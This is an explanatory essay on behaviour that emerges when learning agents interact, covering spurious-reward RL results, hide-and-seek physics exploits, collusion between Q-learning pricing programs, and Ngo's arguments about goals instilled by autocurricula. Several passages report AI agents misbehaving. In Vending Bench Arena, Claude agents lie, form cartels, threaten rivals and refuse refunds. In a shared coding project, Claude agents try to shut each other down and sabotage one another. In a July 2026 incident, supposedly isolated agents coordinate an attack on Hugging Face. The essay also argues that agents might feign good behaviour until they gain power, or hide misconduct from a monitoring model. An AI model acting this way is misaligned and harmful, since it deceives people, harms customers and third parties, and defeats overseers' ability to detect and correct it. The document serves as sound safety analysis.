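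Some Qwen models improve at mathematics under ordinary reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random or wrong, which also complicates these claims. Shao and colleagues first showed this in 2025, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025.

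One explanation is that the model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also argues that such training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

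Another explanation is clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 85% can rise to 100%, since 1.2 × 85% exceeds 100%, but can fall only to 68%. Random updates would therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in program code happens to suit mathematics. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), such updates mainly change how varied the model's text is, and the model learns nothing useful from the rewards.

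Other researchers think this bias is too small to matter and attribute the results to the model's existing abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its basic training and one after some further training. It trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so the difference must come from the models rather than from luck. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

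Self-play could produce gains of this kind too. Both reasoning studies used mostly Qwen models and included MATH-500 in their tests, and the gains on Llama-3.1-8B were small, at 2.0 and 3.2 points. But Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8 points, and training against a random player failed. Both results are evidence against an effect specific to Qwen, although the outcomes of the games against the random player still depended on how the model played. A more direct control would keep the self-play games the same but choose each winner by coin toss.

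## Unplanned behaviour when learned agents interact

Self-play made AlphaGo better at Go, as its developers intended, but agents that learn alongside each other can also develop behaviour that nobody rewarded directly or expected. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents built forts and exploited faults in the physics simulation. In a simulated market, two pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart joined in an attack on another company.

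### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96 steps, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody receives a reward during that period.

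After that, the hiders get +1 when all of them are hidden from the seekers and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other term in the reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents gain nothing directly from touching boxes or ramps. One network controls every agent on both teams, but each agent acts only on what it can observe.

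| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together into a fort and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
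| Later | Hiders lock every box before building the fort |

Each new behaviour made the other team's old one less effective. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but box surfing, their name for riding a box, appeared about 270 million games later. All the earlier stages together had taken less than half that many games.

The sequence of stages depended on varied training conditions. Only four stages appeared when Baker and colleagues removed the walls, and only two when they also limited each team to one agent. This fits Tesauro's advice to add randomness to games without dice.

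### Faults in the physics and gaps in the rules

Box surfing worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort-building, but not box surfing.

Packt Hub lists three other exploits. Hiders used the way objects collided to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When the designers did not penalise hiders for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly.

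Competition made such faults valuable to the agents. A locked fort left the seekers with almost no reward, so any accident that got one of them inside earned noticeably more than usual. But a learner without rivals can also exploit a faulty simulator, so these cases don't show that interaction was necessary.

Agents also found unexpected strategies that didn't break the simulation's physics. In one variant, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The rules allowed this, and it protected the food efficiently.

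### Whether the skills transferred

Baker and colleagues then tested the trained network on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and one that had trained alone and been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both the network that had explored alone and the network that started with random weights on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order it had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. It did slightly worse than the network that had explored alone at counting boxes that moved out of sight. On the task closest to its training, building a shelter around a cylinder, it learned slightly more slowly than the network that started with random weights but reached the same final level.

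On the task of returning to the starting point, the version saved at the last stage did 20% better than the version saved at the first. On the two building tasks, the first version did about as well as later ones, although it was saved before the agents used any tools. The gains therefore seem to come from general abilities such as memory rather than skill with boxes. OpenAI writes that the agent could move objects precisely to build shelters, but couldn't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training.

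### Two pricing programs

Hide-and-seek is zero-sum, but two competing sellers can both gain at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of learning programs set prices in a simulated market to test whether the programs would do this.

In each period, both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and the cheaper firm attracts more customers, but not all of them. If each firm maximised only its own profit for the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price here. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

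The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The table has a row for each pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each price the program could charge next. This makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it used:

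new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row).

In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.2. The sum in the second bracket is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.19, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 6.19 = 6.03. A price can therefore have a high estimate because of how the rival tends to respond, even if it brings less profit now.

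At first the programs choose prices at random, but they do so less often as they learn. The chance of a random price falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The programs exchange no messages, start with no knowledge of the market and are not instructed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit a single owner would earn. In 1,000 repetitions of the main experiment, the average was 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration, it ranged from about 70% to 90%.

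### How cutting the price stopped paying

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting a rival is profitable. Calvano and colleagues first checked this by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and their extra profit nearly disappeared. Programs that gave future profits little weight also priced more competitively. When that weight, δ, was 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%, and the restriction to 15 possible prices could alone account for about 12%.

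They then took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. Afterwards, both followed their learned rules again. The table shows a typical case in which both had settled on a price of 1.78. The prices are averages from the experiment, and the profits are calculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Period | Price of the program that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cut |
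|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.25 |

The cut gained about 0.03 in the first period and lost about 0.07 in the next. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Economists call the rival's response a punishment, but it requires no intention. The rival lowers its price because, after a cut, a lower price has the highest estimate in its table.

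The most convincing evidence of punishment is the response to small price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. If the prices were merely drifting back to a resting point, they wouldn't first move away from it. Profits were also higher in settings where the punishment was harsher.

Each program's pricing was an exact best response to the other's in only about half of the repetitions. But the average shortfall from a best response was about 0.2% of profit, so a cleverer rival would have gained little by undercutting either program. The high prices were close to an equilibrium, which makes them more worrying than a mistake that better software would correct.

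### Objections from real markets

With moderate exploration, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods of learning to settle, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, but a firm would still have to tolerate a long stretch of random pricing.

A firm could avoid this by training its program in a simulation first, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. To test how much of the learning would carry over, Calvano and colleagues matched programs with partners from other pairs. The extra profit immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had its own conventions, much like the Hanabi agents. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time and recovered most of the lost profit. Training in advance would therefore shorten the process, but it would not make prices high from the first day.

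The market was also simpler than most real ones. With three sellers the extra profit fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. When another seller entered and left at random, the extra profit fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues tested each complication separately, whereas a real market may combine them. Every seller also used the same type of algorithm, and no seller had lasting cost changes that its rival couldn't see. Such changes would keep a seller from easily telling whether a rival had cut its price to take customers or because its costs had fallen.

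The experiment shows that collusion can arise without an agreement, but not how often it does in practice. Calvano and colleagues also did not directly compare the agents with people. Faster learning methods might solve the problem of how long the agents take to learn, but the researchers left this question for later work.

### Language models as sellers

Language models bring knowledge of business and cartels that the pricing programs lacked. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which language-model agents run competing businesses.

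Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one in business tasks and one in resisting hostile agents. When it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared. This is better evidence about the cause than the bad behaviour alone, but because both were removed together, it can't show which mattered more. Anderson gives no figures for prices, so the result can't be compared with Calvano's. The behaviour also arose differently, since Calvano's programs found high prices by trial and error in the market where they sold, while Claude brought habits from earlier training and could negotiate in words.

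### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows interaction between deployed agents and is not evidence about self-play training.

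### Do rivals keep supplying new problems?

The main argument for letting agents learn from each other is that rivals keep setting each other harder problems. Whenever one agent finds a better strategy, the others face a new task, so designers don't have to write a long series of exercises. In 2019, Joel Leibo and colleagues called this an autocurriculum. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, adds that competition and cooperation among people may have driven the evolution of human intelligence in the same way.

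Hide-and-seek supports the first part of this argument. The seekers needed ramps once the hiders had built a fort, although nobody had designed a task to teach them about ramps. The comparison with agents that trained alone also supports it. With a reward for exploring and a fully detailed view of the scene, those agents moved the boxes much less than the hide-and-seek agents did.

Baker and colleagues say that their game probably has no strategies beyond the six stages, because the available objects and actions limit what agents can do. A richer world might allow more stages, but the seekers' last new strategy already took hundreds of millions of games to emerge.

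The series of new problems can also stop as it did with the pricing programs. Once both earned more by keeping prices high, neither had an incentive to change. This result is partly due to the training setup, which reduced exploration over time. Still, rivals produce new problems for each other only while they remain opposed, and a game with shared gains doesn't guarantee that they will. Even in zero-sum games, rivals can fail to pose important problems, as KataGo's weakness against rings of stones shows.

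### What goals would such training instil?

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo asks what agents would want after a long autocurriculum. He imagines agents in a large simulated world, rewarded for gathering food. To get more than their rivals, they might learn to communicate, form coalitions and work out the physics of their world. The designers would care about these skills, not the food.

If much of what agents learn comes from dealing with each other, designers can't control it simply by choosing a different reward. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost any situation, so agents might come to pursue them for their own sake. If designers then briefly trained such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself, it might lose the old goal, or it might keep the goal and behave well until it had more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely, because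 it takes only one further inference, while losing the goal means undoing what long training has reinforced.

Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world from early on and rewarding agents for obeying them, even when this conflicts with their other goals. One reader objected that agents might obey only because it helped them survive and gather resources, which is the same problem again. Ngo shared this concern, but hoped that starting a fifth of the way through training would work much better than starting at the end.

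The hide-and-seek results support only the start of Ngo's argument. The agents learned to build forts without any reward for building, but nothing suggests that they acquired a lasting desire to build or to collect boxes. Even their skill at building barely carried over to another task. The networks were small, with 1.6 million weights, so the results may be weak evidence about agents that can plan over long periods.

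The pricing programs pursued profit, the goal their designers gave them, but in a way the designers hadn't planned. Their behaviour harms customers because the reward doesn't include customers' interests, and a check for hidden motives would find nothing wrong.

Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena is closer to Ngo's concern, because earlier training affected what the model did in a new setting. But Anthropic removed the behaviour by changing that training, so the result doesn't show whether a short correction afterwards would have worked. The July incident gives little support to the idea of a general desire for resources because, as Anderson notes, the agents stayed focused on the answers to their cybersecurity test.

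In a later essay, Ngo suggests that competition between people may have produced deception and the desire for power, but he says he doesn't believe all eight claims as stated. One reader pointed out that honesty arose among people in the same way. Another replied that agents might learn to be honest with each other and still deceive humans. None of the three cases settles that dispute, since the hide-and-seek agents and pricing programs couldn't make statements.

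### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents have the same aim but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different aims harm each other even though cooperation would have been better. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, usually in a way that harms someone else.

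The original pricing pairs clearly colluded. Whether the rematched pairs' behaviour counts as miscoordination depends on whose interests are considered, because it reduced the sellers' profits but also lowered the prices their customers paid.

Hide-and-seek fits the division less well. The designers wanted the teams to oppose each other, and neither team could have gained from a truce. Coordination within a team worked, and teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes than a hider alone. Box surfing came from a fault in the simulator, a cause that fits none of the three kinds.

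An Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes is a clearer example of conflict. Several Claude agents shared a software project, but each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language, so they couldn't all complete their tasks. Although nobody had told them to fight, the agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage.

Anderson treats the July incident as collusion, because the agents worked together in a test that OpenAI had designed for independent agents. OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to take tasks from a coordinating agent, which may have made them more willing to defer to others. If so, training for cooperation contributed to the incident, though such training differs from self-play against an opponent. Anderson cautions that many details remain unclear, including how much safety training the agents had received.

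Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. Training agents to work together should reduce miscoordination but may make collusion easier. Training them to resist hostile agents should make them harder to exploit, but it seems to have contributed to threats and cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anderson also doubts that adding another language model to penalise bad behaviour would be enough, because agents that still benefit from the behaviour could learn to hide it.

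The pricing programs sent no messages that could be monitored, but forcing a price cut exposed them by showing how each would respond. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of its market, which they can't do with a human manager.
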